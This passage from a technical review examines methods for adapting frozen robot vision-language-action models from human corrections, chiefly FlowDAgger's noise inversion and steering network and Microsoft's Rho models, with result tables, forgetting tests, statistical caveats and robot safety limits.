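$$\Delta t\, L < 1$$

where $L$, the Lipschitz constant, is the largest factor by which a small change in the vector can change the velocity. In the example $L$ is 1 and $\Delta t$ is 0.5, so each iteration halves the remaining error. A policy with ten flow steps needs an $L$ below 10.

The iteration converges faster when the demonstrations are more varied. For a perfectly trained flow with ten steps, $L$ can be calculated directly if the demonstrated actions follow a normal distribution. If their standard deviation is 0.2 times that of the noise, $L$ is about 2.6, and five iterations remove about 99.9% of the error at every step. If it is only 0.01 times that of the noise, $L$ rises to about 9.9. The condition still holds, but five iterations remove less than 5% of the error at the last step. Precise tasks such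 as plug insertion tend to have uniform demonstrations, so their corrections may be the hardest to invert. Murray and colleagues list "poorly conditioned generative dynamics" among the situations where their inversion loses accuracy.

### How accurate the inversion has to be

To find out whether these errors matter, Murray and colleagues inverted the same 29 action chunks from a simulated assembly task with each of four methods. They also trained steering networks on the noise inputs from each method and measured success on assembly and hammering. The error in the table is the typical difference between the original and regenerated actions, whose values range from −1 to 1.

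| Inversion method | Error | Time per chunk | Assembly | Hammering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One explicit reverse pass | 0.18 | 0.32 s | 59% | 71% |
| Gradient search for the noise input | 0.17 | 1.35 s | 79% | 75% |
| Repeated correction of the whole path | 0.15 | 1.66 s | 77% | 68% |
| Fixed-point iteration at each step | 0.04 | 0.46 s | 87% | 96% |

The frozen model succeeded in 64% of assembly attempts, so training on the explicit pass made it worse. Image generators can use such a pass because they often take hundreds of steps, which makes each step's error tiny. A robot policy takes about ten steps, and its actions are small numbers, so the same error is a larger part of the movement. The success rates are less precise than the ranking suggests. In the paper's main comparison, FlowDAgger scored 84% on hammering with the same inversion, 12 percentage points lower than here.

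A month before FlowDAgger, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) deliberately used the explicit pass in *Improving Robotic Generalist Policies via Flow Reversal Steering*. A person or a vision-language model indicates only a rough direction, such as forward or left. Software turns this into a straight movement, inverts it with the explicit pass and lets the frozen model regenerate it. The result keeps the same general direction but shifts towards a sensible action, such as reaching for a bowl. The toy example shows a similar shift, since its velocity draws every number towards 1 and the explicit pass turned 0.8 into 0.8875.

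This pull is useful when the input is a vague hint, but it undoes part of what the operator wanted when the input is a precise correction, so the two papers do not really conflict. One version of the reversal method also has a safeguard that FlowDAgger lacks. The robot first carries out the regenerated movements, and training keeps only those that led to success. A steering network trained this way, by imitation alone, raised success by up to 95 percentage points after less than a minute of training.

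More iterations do not solve every case. In UniSteer, Lu and colleagues increased the number from 4 to 32 per step on all their human corrections. The median squared error fell from 0.00075 to 0.00009, but the mean fell only from 0.0025 to 0.0020, so a minority of corrections remained hard to reproduce even with 32 iterations. These may be the corrections furthest from the model's usual movements, and therefore the ones the robot most needs to learn.

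### What the steering network learns

The network minimises the average squared difference between its output and the recovered noise inputs:

$$\mathcal{L}(\phi) = \mathbb{E}_{(s,w^*)\sim\mathcal{D}}\, \lVert \pi_\phi(s) - w^* \rVert^2$$

FlowDAgger's network predicts every number in the noise input, unlike DSRL's. This is feasible because every correction provides a target for each number, so the network does not have to search.

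The dataset $\mathcal{D}$ consists of two buffers. The first holds the inverted corrections, and the second holds the noise inputs and the robot's sensor readings from runs that the policy completed successfully without help. Someone or something has to judge which runs succeeded. Each training batch takes half of its examples from each buffer, as in IWR. Without the second buffer, the network would fit the few corrected situations and could output almost anything elsewhere.

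The second buffer may improve the policy as well as preserve old behaviour. In the first round, its noise inputs are random draws that happened to lead to success. A network trained on them with squared error will predict something close to their average in each situation, replacing varied noise with steady noise. Since steady noise can improve a policy by itself, some of FlowDAgger's gain may come from this effect rather than the corrections. Training the network on the second buffer alone would show how much, but the paper does not include this test.

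The FlowDAgger paper does not describe a limit on the size of the noise input, a safeguard that DSRL uses. Inversion may therefore return extreme noise values when an operator's movement is very different from those the model usually produces. Because the loss squares the error, one such target can outweigh many ordinary ones in training. Murray and colleagues write that for such movements inversion recovers the closest behaviour the model can represent, but they do not test what the robot does.

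### Twelve simulated tasks

The main experiment used MetaWorld, a set of simulated tasks for a single robot arm, with π0.5 as the frozen model. Each method received 50 extra episodes per task. The result for each task is an average over three training runs, with 25 test attempts per run.

| Method | What it changes | Content of the 50 episodes | Mean success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen π0.5 | Nothing | – | 53% |
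| DSRL | Noise input | Unaided attempts with a reward | 55% |
| Residual policy | Finished action | Runs with corrections | 64% |
| LoRA | Small additions to the weights | Runs with corrections | 68% |
| Full fine-tuning | All weights | Complete demonstrations | 71% |
| FlowDAgger | Noise input | Runs with corrections | 78% |

FlowDAgger had the highest success rate on eight of the twelve tasks. Full fine-tuning did better at picking objects from a bin (76% against 69%) and closing a box (70% against 59%), and LoRA did better at turning a dial (88% against 75%). The residual policy had the highest rate on a door lock (85% against 75%). Murray and colleagues explain that a residual works well when the same small shift fixes the mistake every time, as it does with the lock. On the assembly and hand-insertion tasks, the residual policy's success rate first rose and then fell below that of the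 frozen model. FlowDAgger improved steadily on all five tasks for which the paper shows training progress.

Each method had the same number of episodes, but demonstrations take more operator time than corrections. Fine-tuning therefore received more human effort than FlowDAgger, yet FlowDAgger still performed better. The comparison puts DSRL at a disadvantage because DSRL needs no operator and can practise for as long as the robot is free. Its 55% result shows that it learns little from 50 attempts when rewarded only for success, but not how well it would perform after 500.

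LoRA and the residual policy used the same kind of corrections as FlowDAgger but gained less, so Murray and colleagues conclude that FlowDAgger's advantage comes from where the correction acts. That is reasonable for those two methods, but the team did not fine-tune all of the model's weights on corrections. The model in the full fine-tuning row learned from demonstrations, so the seven-point gap between it and FlowDAgger could come from the kind of data, the part of the system that learned, or both.

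According to the paper's appendix, scripted experts (programs written to do the task) rather than people supplied the actions for the MetaWorld inversion test and the corrections for another simulated model. The twelve-task test probably used them too. A script reads object positions directly from the simulator and always responds the same way, so similar situations produce similar noise targets, which are easy for a small network to learn. People are less consistent, and Murray and colleagues acknowledge that inconsistent or biased corrections would carry over into the adapted policy, but they did not measure how much this would reduce performance.

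The method also worked with other kinds of models. Cosmos-Policy is a world-action model, which predicts what will happen next and generates the robot's actions together. Its noise input covers both and has more than 100,000 numbers, too many for the steering network to learn directly, so the network usually predicts 64 coefficients that summarise them. On seven MetaWorld tasks, its mean success rose from 53% to 74%, while π0.5 rose from 53% to 79%. With Nvidia's GR00T N1.7, success on a single new task rose from 60% to nearly 100% after 20 episodes. A small diffusion policy that lifts a cube improved from about 48% to 97%. The last two results come from one training run each, with 15 test attempts per measurement.

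Training needs about 8 GB of graphics memory, no more than running π0.5 does, so a computer that can operate the robot can also train it.

### What happened to the other skills

To test for forgetting, Murray and colleagues adapted π0.5 to hammering and measured its success on five other tasks that the original model had almost mastered.

| Method | Hammering | Door | Drawer | Faucet | Plate | Push | Mean of the other five |
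|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen π0.5 | 40% | 100% | 100% | 96% | 88% | 96% | 96% |
| FlowDAgger | 84% | 88% | 100% | 96% | 100% | 56% | 88% |
| Residual policy | 56% | 88% | 68% | 80% | 100% | 8% | 69% |
| LoRA | 68% | 80% | 0% | 36% | 0% | 36% | 30% |
| Full fine-tuning | 80% | 12% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 2% |

FlowDAgger improved hammering the most and preserved the other skills best, but success at pushing still fell from 96% to 56%, even though no weight in π0.5 had changed. The steering network chooses the noise input on every task, so during pushing it steered the model in situations that the network had never trained on. An operator who looked only at the average of 88% would miss that the robot had become unreliable at pushing.

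This loss is easy to reverse. Without the steering network, π0.5 behaves exactly as before, so an engineer could use the network for hammering and turn it off for pushing. FlowDAgger has no gate to decide which task the robot is doing, so something else would have to. A company that fine-tunes the model can also go back to its old checkpoint, but switching between several copies of a large model takes far more memory than switching between small networks.

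The 2% for full fine-tuning is close to a worst case. The model trained on 50 demonstrations of hammering, and the paper doesn't mention replay, which means mixing old examples into the new training data. In *Can Vision-Language-Action Models Learn from Real-World Data Continually without Forgetting?*, Zhu, Hong and colleagues (2026) taught π0.5 five tasks in succession on real robots, with and without replay. They then scored it on all five, giving partial credit for unfinished attempts. Without replay, the average score was 31.4 out of 100 for one-arm tasks and 38.3 for two-arm tasks. With replay, it was 97.2 for both. Storing 2% of the old episodes was enough to prevent any loss on average.

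Simulations gave similar results. *RECALL* (2026) examined a different type of VLA, which produces actions piece by piece, as a language model produces words. It reports 56.4% success on the tasks the model was meant to retain when it trained only on new recovery data, compared with 95.6% when old data was mixed in. Training on the new data alone also failed to teach the new tasks, where success was 0.4% instead of 49.2%. According to *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026), π0 lost about 70 percentage points on earlier tasks in one benchmark without replay, but lost nothing with it. Brief fine-tuning also restored skills that had seemed lost, which suggests that the model had kept much of what it needed for them.

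Forgetting also depends on the type of training. *Simple Recipe Works* (2026) found little of it when VLAs learned one task after another through reinforcement learning, even without measures to prevent it. But *Near-Zero Forgetting Is Not Enough* (2026) points out that studies reporting almost no forgetting had not checked whether the models could still handle unfamiliar conditions on the tasks they had learned. The FlowDAgger test did not check this either.

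Fine-tuning with replay would have been a stronger comparison for FlowDAgger than the fine-tuning tested in the paper, and might have preserved more than 88%. FlowDAgger's most practical advantage over replay is that it needs none of the original training data.

### Eight tasks on real robots

The robot experiments used two pairs of arms, one made by Franka and the other by Universal Robots. Several tasks had appeared in the January videos of Rho-alpha, but this time Murray and colleagues counted successes before and after the corrections and compared FlowDAgger with fine-tuning on demonstrations. They report 30 attempts per result.

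| Task | Episodes | Frozen model | Full fine-tuning | FlowDAgger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picking up a block | 5 | 73% | 80% | 90% |
| Stacking glassware | 5 | 26% | 53% | 76% |
| Pushing a button | 10 | 60% | 73% | 73% |
| Moving a slider | 5 | 36% | 43% | 66% |
| Pulling a wire | 10 | 40% | 53% | 70% |
| Stacking Jenga blocks | 5 | 76% | 90% | 86% |
| Packing a toolbox | 10 | 13% | 63% | 80% |
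| Inserting a plug | 20 | 60% | 66% | 72% |

Ten episodes with corrections raised success at packing the toolbox from 4 of 30 attempts (13%) to 24 of 30 (80%). The glassware result is almost as striking because it took only five episodes, which a company could collect in an afternoon.

The paper's text says that FlowDAgger beat fine-tuning on every task except Jenga, but its own results show a tie on the button task. On Jenga, FlowDAgger succeeded 26 times and fine-tuning 27. With so few attempts per task, chance could explain the difference between the two methods on any one of them. Averaged over all eight tasks, the success rate was 48% for the frozen model, 65% after fine-tuning and 77% with FlowDAgger. Chance is an unlikely explanation for the 12-point gap between FlowDAgger and fine-tuning, since each method had some 240 attempts.

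Plug insertion gained only 12 points, reaching 72%, although it had the most episodes (20). The robot still failed more than a quarter of the time on the kind of task that Microsoft had used to illustrate learning from corrections. No number of successes in 30 attempts gives 72% (21 would be 70% and 22 would be 73%), but 18 successes in 25 would.

The robot tests did not include the other correction methods, so FlowDAgger's advantage over LoRA and residual policies has been shown only in simulation. They also did not measure forgetting, so a company using the method on a robot with several jobs would have to test whether ten corrections on the toolbox task had affected the robot's other jobs.

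### Comparisons by other groups

By December 2026, researchers elsewhere had made some of the missing comparisons. In simulation, Wang and colleagues used four methods to train π0.5 on the same data for seven tasks, then tested each resulting policy 1,400 times. A motion-planning program provided the corrections after the policy failed. HG-DAgger, which adjusts the model's weights to imitate corrections, raised success from 67.3% to 82.1%, while RECAP raised it to 76.5%. Two methods that train the model to prefer the corrected movement over the failed one reached 71.9% and 63.1%, the latter worse than no extra training. The test did not include FlowDAgger, but the results support its reliance on imitation, at least when corrections are as clean as those from a program.

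A reward can still help when a robot learns from human corrections. When Lu and colleagues trained UniSteer's steering network on human corrections alone, the robot succeeded in 82.5% of attempts, averaged over picking up a spoon and inserting a square part. With reinforcement learning afterwards, it succeeded in 95%, or five more of the 40 attempts (20 per task). The difference gives a rough idea of how much FlowDAgger may lose by not using a reward.

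The most direct outside test of FlowDAgger appeared in September 2026. In *PreferenceFlow*, Tang, Shi and colleagues (2026) ran FlowDAgger's official code for π0.5 on a real Franka arm that had to insert an Ethernet plug, a USB plug, a SATA connector (used for computer drives) and a charger. They first fine-tuned π0.5 on 50 demonstrations per task, then collected 50 episodes with takeovers per task. They tested each method 50 times on each task.

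| Method | Mean success over four insertion tasks |
|---|---|
| π0.5 before corrections | 69.0% |
| FlowDAgger | 78.5% |
| Full fine-tuning on the takeovers | 84.5% |
| PreferenceFlow | 90.5% |

This includes the comparison that the FlowDAgger paper lacks, between FlowDAgger and fine-tuning all the weights when both learn from takeovers. Fine-tuning did better, but by only 12 successes in 200 attempts, which could be due to chance. FlowDAgger's gain of 9.5 points is close to the 12 points it achieved on plug insertion in Microsoft's own test, so its effect on this kind of task seems real but modest.

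PreferenceFlow, the team's own method, also keeps π0.5 frozen. It compares what the person did with what the model would have done from the same starting point, and trains a small network to score the person's movement higher than the model's. During operation, it pushes each flow step in the direction that raises the score. With ten episodes of takeovers per task, it matched FlowDAgger's result from 50.

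Developers rarely tune a rival method as carefully as their own, and this test also put FlowDAgger at a disadvantage through the length of its training examples. FlowDAgger inverted complete chunks of 50 actions, or about 1.7 seconds at 30 actions per second. A person who freed a plug in 1.5 seconds therefore produced no training example for FlowDAgger, while the same 45 actions gave PreferenceFlow 36 overlapping examples of ten actions each. The episodes contained only two to five seconds of human control, sometimes spread over several takeovers, so FlowDAgger may have lost much of the data. The team did not test how much of the gap this explains.

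The frozen model's limited range of movements is an unlikely explanation. In a further test, π0.5 produced five chunks from ordinary random noise at each decision, and the robot carried out the highest-scoring one. It succeeded in 92% of attempts. π0.5 could therefore already produce the movements needed to insert the plugs when given random noise, but FlowDAgger's steering network had not learned to choose them often enough.

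## The Rho models of September 2026 and their robot tests

In September 2026, Microsoft Research released Rho, a family of VLAs for two-armed robots, together with the first tests of FlowDAgger on a Microsoft model. Anyone can download the weights and the code for fine-tuning the models and training them on corrections. Rho has 5.22 billion weights. The action expert accounts for 542 million of them, and the rest belong to a vision-language model that Microsoft derived from a Phi model about three times as large.

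The Rho family has a base model and three versions, each for a particular robot. I2RT's YAM Box is a portable pair of six-jointed arms common in research laboratories. The UR AI Trainer has two UR5e arms, the type shown in the January plug video. The FR3 Duo has two seven-jointed arms from Franka and is the only physical robot on which the team tested Rho's learning from corrections.

### Is Rho the same model as Rho-alpha?

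Bagaria and colleagues never mention Rho-alpha in their report on Rho. The report came from a team led by Kolobov, eight months after Microsoft Research had promised a technical description of Rho-alpha. Rho and Rho-alpha both start from Phi and use simulated data from Isaac Sim, and the robots in both projects worked on BusyBox, plugs and toolboxes. The Rho team also thanks Teradyne Robotics as a participant in the Research Early Access Program, which Microsoft had opened for Rho-alpha. Rho very probably grew out of the same project, but we can only guess whether it replaces Rho-alpha or exists alongside it.

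The clearest difference between Rho and Rho-alpha is touch. Microsoft presented it in January as the sense that set Rho-alpha apart, while Rho works from camera images, the instruction and the positions of the arms. One member of the team tried several ways of adding touch to Rho, but the report does not describe them. Bagaria and colleagues explain that little touch data exists because the sensors lack a common standard, have technical shortcomings and are rare on working robots. These problems already existed in January. Because Rho does not use touch, its results do not show how useful touch is, and they are only indirect evidence of how well Rho-alpha would learn from corrections.

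### Four stages of training

Rho's training separates learning to control a robot from learning to do a task. The stage between the two is called midtraining.

| Stage | Data | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Demonstrations from more than a dozen types of robot, plus questions about images | Nearly all weights |
| Midtraining | About 260 to 300 hours of demonstrations on one robot, across 19 to 65 families of tasks | Nearly all weights |
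| Fine-tuning | About 100 to 2,000 demonstrations of the target tasks | Nearly all weights |
| Corrections | 15 episodes with takeovers per task on the physical robot | A small steering network |

In pretraining, nine out of ten updates use robot data and the rest use questions about images, such as where a table has free space. The questions keep the model from losing its ability to understand images and language while it learns to move. To test the questions' effect, Bagaria and colleagues pretrained models on 15% of the data and fine-tuned each on eight simulated two-armed tasks. Success averaged 67.3% with the questions, 65.2% with robot data alone and 61.0% without any pretraining on robot data.

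All robots share one format for actions. At each moment of a chunk, an arm gets three numbers for position, six for orientation and one for the gripper. The position and orientation are relative to the gripper's position and orientation at the start of the chunk. This makes the model less likely to memorise where the socket stood in the demonstrations than if it learned absolute positions. It also reduces the build-up of small errors that occurs when each action is relative to the one before it.

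The team also cut the parts of its own demonstrations that contained operator errors. This should make the robot's movements cleaner, but it probably also removes some of the few examples of a person recovering from an error. Corrections can supply such examples later.

### What midtraining saves

Bagaria and colleagues found that midtraining halves the number of demonstrations needed for a new task. They tested this in RoboTwin 2.0, a simulator, with a pair of UR5 arms. They midtrained one copy of Rho on 45 tasks and skipped midtraining for another. They then trained both on five other tasks, using an eighth, a quarter, half or all of the 2,750 available demonstrations. The midtrained copy did as well with a quarter of the data as the other did with half, and the pattern held until performance levelled off. It also held when the testers added clutter and changed the lighting.

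A quarter of the data is about 140 demonstrations per task, and midtraining saves the same number per task at this level of success. But midtraining used about 23,000 demonstrations. A company that had to record them would need to teach its robot about 170 tasks before it had saved as many demonstrations as it recorded. Microsoft has already done this midtraining for the three supported robots, but owners of other robots can start only from the base model.

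A test on the physical FR3 Duo supports the same conclusion. After identical fine-tuning on plug insertion, the robot succeeded in 18 of 30 attempts without midtraining, 23 after one pass through the midtraining data and 26 after two. Much of the improvement came with plugs in unusual positions near the edge of the workspace, where the demonstrations provided little guidance.

Midtraining also complicates the comparison between Rho and other models. On the FR3 Duo, Rho averaged 80% over five tasks, against 50% for GR00T N1.7 and 47% for π0.5. On the UR AI Trainer, it packed a toolbox in 47% of attempts, against 17% for GR00T N1.7 and 20% for π0.5. All the models trained on the same demonstrations of each task, but only Rho had first trained on hundreds of hours of data from the same type of robot. On plug insertion, Rho led the better rival by 20 percentage points, but leaving out midtraining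 lowered its score by 27 points, so the robot-specific data could explain its whole lead on that task. On the YAM Box, with about 2,000 demonstrations of BusyBox tasks, Rho and π0.5 tied at 90%.

### How FlowDAgger is built into Rho

The steering network is part of Rho's own checkpoint, where Murray and colleagues had attached a separate network with its own encoder for observations. Before each action chunk, the frozen vision-language part turns the camera views and the instruction into a long list of feature vectors, one for each patch of an image and each piece of text. The steering network averages these vectors, adds the current state of the arms and computes a noise input:

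$$w = 3\tanh\left(f_\phi(\bar h, q)\right)$$

Here $\bar h$ is the average of the feature vectors, $q$ is the state of the arms, and $f_\phi$ is a network with three layers of 1,024 units. It has roughly 5 or 6 million weights, about a thousandth as many as Rho. The noise input is 512 numbers, 32 for each of 16 steps.

Reusing the features saves computation, but averaging them discards detail. If a plug lies a centimetre further left, only a few of the 256 patches in each view change much, so the average barely changes. The steering network only has to recognise the kind of situation well enough to choose a suitable noise input. It does not have to locate the plug precisely, because the action expert still receives the complete list of features.

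$\tanh$ maps any number into the range from −1 to 1, so every number in the noise input stays between −3 and 3. If $f_\phi$ outputs 0.5, the result is about 1.4, and if it outputs 50, the result is no more than 3. The July paper did not have this limit.

A second addition filters out corrections that the frozen model cannot reproduce. After running the model backwards to find the noise input $w^*$ for a correction $a^*$, the computer runs it forwards again and compares the result with what the robot had done. It discards the example if

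$$\frac{1}{n}\left\lVert G_\theta(s, w^*) - a^* \right\rVert^2 > 0.001$$

where $n$ is the number of values in the chunk. The limit corresponds to a typical error of about 0.03 per value. On the FR3 Duo, Rho measures movements in standard deviations of the demonstrated ones. If the limit applies on this scale, and the demonstrated movements had a standard deviation of 5 cm, the typical error could be at most 1.6 mm.

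This filter keeps out misleading training targets, which matters because Murray and colleagues had found that inaccurate inversion could leave a policy worse than before. However, it may also remove the corrections the robot most needs. Bagaria and colleagues do not report how many corrections they discarded. On the physical robot, they used three iterations to undo each flow step, while the July paper used five. In that paper's tests on π0.5, three iterations left an average squared error of 0.004, four times the limit for Rho. The models and tasks differ, so this does not give a rejection rate for Rho, but knowing that rate would help show how much of an operator's effort reaches the model.

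The filter also does not account for the bound. If a correction requires a noise value of 4 and the model reproduces the movement accurately from that value, the example passes the filter. But the steering network cannot output more than 3, so training on this example pushes its output toward 3 and can never bring it to 4.

Rho's shorter chunks help it learn from brief takeovers. A chunk of 16 steps lasts just over half a second on the FR3 Duo. If the operator takes over in the middle of a chunk, the computer combines the robot's actions before the takeover and the person's actions after it into one training example. Short corrections therefore still produce training data, unlike in the PreferenceFlow team's test of FlowDAgger on π0.5, which used only complete chunks of 50 actions. But the first part of a mixed example may contain the mistake that prompted the takeover. The Sirius system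 gave such actions a weight of zero.

### In what sense the robot learns during operation

Corrections collected during operation can be used to update a robot's model in two main ways. Batch updating trains a new fixed version, which then replaces the old one. Live updating changes the model while it controls the robot.

Retraining between two attempts is realistic with FlowDAgger, because inverting a correction takes about half a second and a round of training on Rho consists of 100 updates to a small network. Fine-tuning Rho that often is not realistic, since a task on the FR3 Duo takes 50,000 updates to almost the entire model on four data-centre graphics processors.

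The tests of Rho show that a robot improves after a batch of corrections collected during operation. They do not show how it behaves while its policy is changing, for example whether a correction makes it worse at something else within minutes. An operator supplied corrections while the robot worked, and the steering network learned from them, but Bagaria and colleagues evaluated the robot separately, using one saved checkpoint that did not change during the scored attempts. They do not say how often they loaded a new version onto the FR3 Duo during the 15 episodes of corrections.

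Rho therefore has a retraining cycle, unlike Rho-alpha as described on Microsoft's Azure page, but the cycle is short and does not change the main model.

Of the two arrangements, live updating can reveal the next mistake sooner, because the robot starts to visit new situations as soon as it improves. But a bad correction also takes effect sooner, and the operator has to supervise a robot whose behavior may have changed since the previous attempt. Xu and colleagues found in 2025 that more frequent updates made a residual policy fail completely on one task. Nobody has published the same comparison for Rho.

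### Corrections in simulation

The first test used six of the 50 tasks in the MetaWorld simulator. Bagaria and colleagues undertrained Rho on all 50 to leave room for improvement, then adapted it with 50 episodes of corrections per task.

| Task | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Assembly | 45% | 78% |
| Pulling with a stick | 58% | 78% |
| Picking an object out of a hole | 22% | 37% |
| Inserting an object by hand | 73% | 86% |
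| Hammering | 92% | 100% |
| Basketball | 55% | 61% |
| Average | 57.5% | 73.3% |

With 100 attempts per task before and after, the 95% interval for the average gain is about 11 to 21 percentage points, so chance in the test attempts does not explain the improvement on these six tasks. For basketball, the interval is −8 to 20 points, so the small gain could be chance. These intervals do not account for variation between training runs, because the team does not report repeating the training.

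The corrections came from a program that had access to the exact state of the simulation. The program took over at a random point in each episode and kept control until the end, whether or not the robot had made a mistake. These corrections resemble demonstrations that begin in the middle of a task more than a person's responses to errors. The result shows that Rho can learn from such data, but the test did not include the most difficult part of an operator's job, noticing a mistake in time.

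Rho's result on LIBERO, another set of simulated tasks, also includes corrections from a program. The adapted model averaged 97.9%, slightly above the best published figure for a rival, 97.2%. But in a separate comparison of action experts, Bagaria and colleagues report 98.3% for Rho on LIBERO, apparently without corrections. The set-ups may have differed slightly, but the two figures provide no evidence that corrections help a policy that already succeeds almost every time.

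### Corrections on the FR3 Duo

The test on a physical robot used two tasks. In test-tube assembly, the robot picks up a tube and a cork, closes the tube and puts it into a rack. In plug insertion, one arm steadies a power strip while the other removes an adapter, turns it and inserts it into a second strip. Each policy started from the midtrained FR3 Duo model and learned from 150 demonstrations. An operator then used a SpaceMouse to correct it during 15 more episodes.

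For each task, the team chose ten difficult starting positions, with objects at the edge of the workspace or turned in unusual directions. The operator gave corrections on these positions, and the robot attempted each one three times in the scored tests before and after the corrections.

| | Test-tube assembly | Plug insertion |
|---|---|---|
| Before corrections | 9 of 30 (17% to 48%) | 20 of 30 (49% to 81%) |
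| After corrections | 21 of 30 (52% to 83%) | 28 of 30 (79% to 98%) |
| Gain in percentage points | 40 (15 to 59) | 27 (6 to 45) |
| Gain if there were only ten independent trials | 40 (−3 to 67) | 27 (−10 to 57) |

The ranges are 95% intervals, calculated with Wilson's method for the success rates and Newcombe's for the gains. If all 30 attempts were independent, chance would be unlikely to explain either improvement.

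The attempts were not fully independent, because each position was used three times. If a tube stands just out of comfortable reach, the robot may fail all three attempts for the same reason. This is even more likely after the corrections, because the steering network always chooses the same noise input for the same observation. Attempts at the same position then differ only slightly, in the placement of objects, the camera images and the contact between parts.

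The last row of the table shows the extreme case, in which three attempts at a position are worth no more than one, and both intervals include zero. The actual value of three attempts is somewhere between one and three. For the plug, neither 20 nor 28 is a multiple of three, so at least one position before and one after must have produced mixed results. The robot was also tested on the same ten positions both times, which makes the comparison more precise than the intervals suggest if most positions improved and few got worse. Results for each position would settle this, but the team published only the totals.

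The scores for partial progress show that the plug policy improved at insertion. Picking up the plug earned half a point, and inserting it earned the other half. Before the corrections, the robot had 20 complete successes and ten failures, with an average score of 83.3%, so it must have picked up the plug in every failed attempt and then failed to insert it. The two failures after the corrections were of the same kind. With the test tubes, the corrections made failures rarer, but the average failed attempt still completed only about one and a half of the four stages.

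### Did the corrections matter, or the extra data?

The experiment does not show what caused the improvement, because it included no comparison with 15 additional demonstrations from the same ten positions. The original 150 demonstrations covered these parts of the workspace poorly, so any new data from those areas might have helped. In the July tests on other companies' models, FlowDAgger did better on average than fine-tuning on an equal number of demonstrations. It is therefore plausible that the method itself helped Rho, but the models and most of the tasks in those tests were different.

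A fair test would need at least two more policies. One would be trained by ordinary fine-tuning on 15 demonstrations at the difficult positions. The other would use the same demonstrations, after inversion, to train the steering network. The second policy would show whether takeovers are better than complete demonstrations, and comparing the two would show what steering adds.

Bagaria and colleagues also did not report a test on other positions afterwards. They state that the experiment was meant to measure how quickly a policy adapts to a known weak region, which is useful for a factory where most failures happen in one corner of the table. But a network that had only memorised ten layouts would pass this test, as would one that had become worse everywhere else.

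Testing the other starting positions could change the conclusion. If one attempt in ten starts from a difficult position, a gain of 27 points at those positions raises overall success by 2.7 points, and a loss of only three points at all the others would cancel it. Such a loss is plausible, because FlowDAgger's steering network lowered success at an unrelated task by 40 points in the July experiment on forgetting. However, the other positions are more similar to the training data than a different task is, which may limit the loss or even extend the gain to them.

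Packing the toolbox would have been another good task for a correction test. Rho succeeded in 47% of attempts on the UR AI Trainer, which left plenty of room to improve, and FlowDAgger had made its largest gain in the July robot tests on a similar task. The team did not publish a correction test for Rho on that robot or on the YAM Box.

### Safeguards around the robot

While corrections were being collected, the operator could take over or press an emergency stop at any time. In the scored attempts, nobody was allowed to correct the robot, but an operator stayed within reach of the emergency stop and ended an attempt if further movement could damage something. An attempt that triggered a safety stop counted as a failure, so stopping the robot to prevent damage could not improve a policy's score.

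Several safeguards did not depend on the person. The robot's controllers limited the positions of the joints, the area the arms could reach, the size of the actions and the movement of the grippers. If a target would have violated a joint limit on the FR3 Duo, its controller moved the target back to a reachable pose. Software watchdogs stopped the arms if commands from the computer were interrupted. All these limits applied to the final action, whichever noise input had led to it.

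The limit on the noise input is weaker because, like the one in DSRL, it restricts each number separately. The 512 numbers together can still be unlikely as random noise. The length of a random noise input, the square root of the sum of its squared numbers, is almost always close to $\sqrt{512}$, or about 23. If the steering network sets every number to 3 or −3, the length is about 68.

A limit on the input also does not translate directly into a limit on the movement. If $L$ is the largest factor by which a change in the vector can change the velocity, each of the $K$ flow steps can enlarge a difference by a factor of at most $1 + L/K$. For two noise inputs $w$ and $w'$, this gives

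$$\lVert G_\theta(s,w) - G_\theta(s,w') \rVert \le \left(1 + \frac{L}{K}\right)^K \lVert w - w' \rVert$$

With ten steps and an $L$ of 5, the factor is about 58. Real models usually enlarge differences far less, but the guarantee from the limit alone is too loose to ensure that an arm stays away from a person. The controller's limits provide that kind of guarantee more directly.

Familiar movements can also cause harm. Pushing a plug forward by 3 cm is correct when the socket is free but dangerous when someone's finger is in the way. Ordinary noise does not prevent collisions either. In simulated tests of Rho without corrections, Bagaria and colleagues counted an average of 1.02 collisions with the surroundings and 0.48 slips per attempt. More than two thirds of the collisions came from turning valves, where every tested model had at least five per attempt. In the other seven tasks, Rho had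 about one collision in every three attempts.

Bagaria and colleagues advise developers to update a robot only under human supervision, with safeguards suited to the machine, limits on its workspace and "evaluation gates before deployment", which are tests that each new version must pass before it is used. They also warn that corrections have to be timely and consistent. They do not specify which tasks a gate should include, how many attempts it needs or what result is good enough.

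The number of attempts needed depends on how rare failures have to be. If a robot completes $n$ independent attempts without a failure, its true failure rate could still be as high as about $3/n$ at 95% confidence. That limit is 10% after 30 perfect attempts and falls to 1% after about 300. At up to 30 seconds per attempt, as in the main FR3 Duo tests, 300 attempts take up to two and a half hours, plus the time to reset the scene. A team could do this once after a batch of 15 corrected episodes. Repeating it after each of the 15 episodes would take up to 37.5 hours of attempts for a single task, so a robot that updates that often would need a much smaller test or would have to run versions that nobody had tested as thoroughly.

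## Adapting robots without takeovers in 2026

Learning from corrections requires a person next to the robot who notices mistakes in time and can fix them. By late 2026, a company whose robot kept missing a socket could do without that person by starting with a better model, recording new demonstrations, letting the robot practise alone, explaining the task in words, or putting a general-purpose language model in control.

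### Starting with a better model

One alternative to correcting a robot during operation is to pretrain its model well enough that it needs no corrections. This also avoids retraining, which can make a model forget what it has learned. In April 2026, Physical Intelligence published π0.7, a VLA with about 5 billion weights, and tested it without fine-tuning it for particular tasks.

Developers usually select only good demonstrations, because a model that trains on both good and bad ones tends to average them. Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026), in *π0.7*, kept the bad ones and described them in the prompt, the information the model receives along with the camera images. A training prompt names the task and the next step, such as picking up a peeler. It also gives the speed of the recording, a quality score from 1 to 5 and whether the robot made a mistake, and sometimes includes pictures of how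 the scene should look a few seconds later. In operation, the prompt always specifies quality 5, no mistakes and a high speed. RECAP's "positive" label works the same way but gives less detail.

π0.7 can therefore learn from recordings that many developers would throw away, including failures, practice runs by π*0.6 and runs in which a person intervened. Corrections made on one robot thus help to train a model for many. π0.7 matched the specialised π*0.6 models at making espresso, building boxes and folding laundry, and was faster than they were at boxes and the more varied laundry. Versions trained without the robots' own test runs, or without the descriptions of quality and speed, did worse on all of these tasks.

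The researchers also had π0.7 fold T-shirts with two UR5e arms, although its training data contained no laundry folding by these arms. It succeeded in 80% of attempts. Ten expert operators, who had also never folded a shirt with these arms, succeeded in 80.6%.

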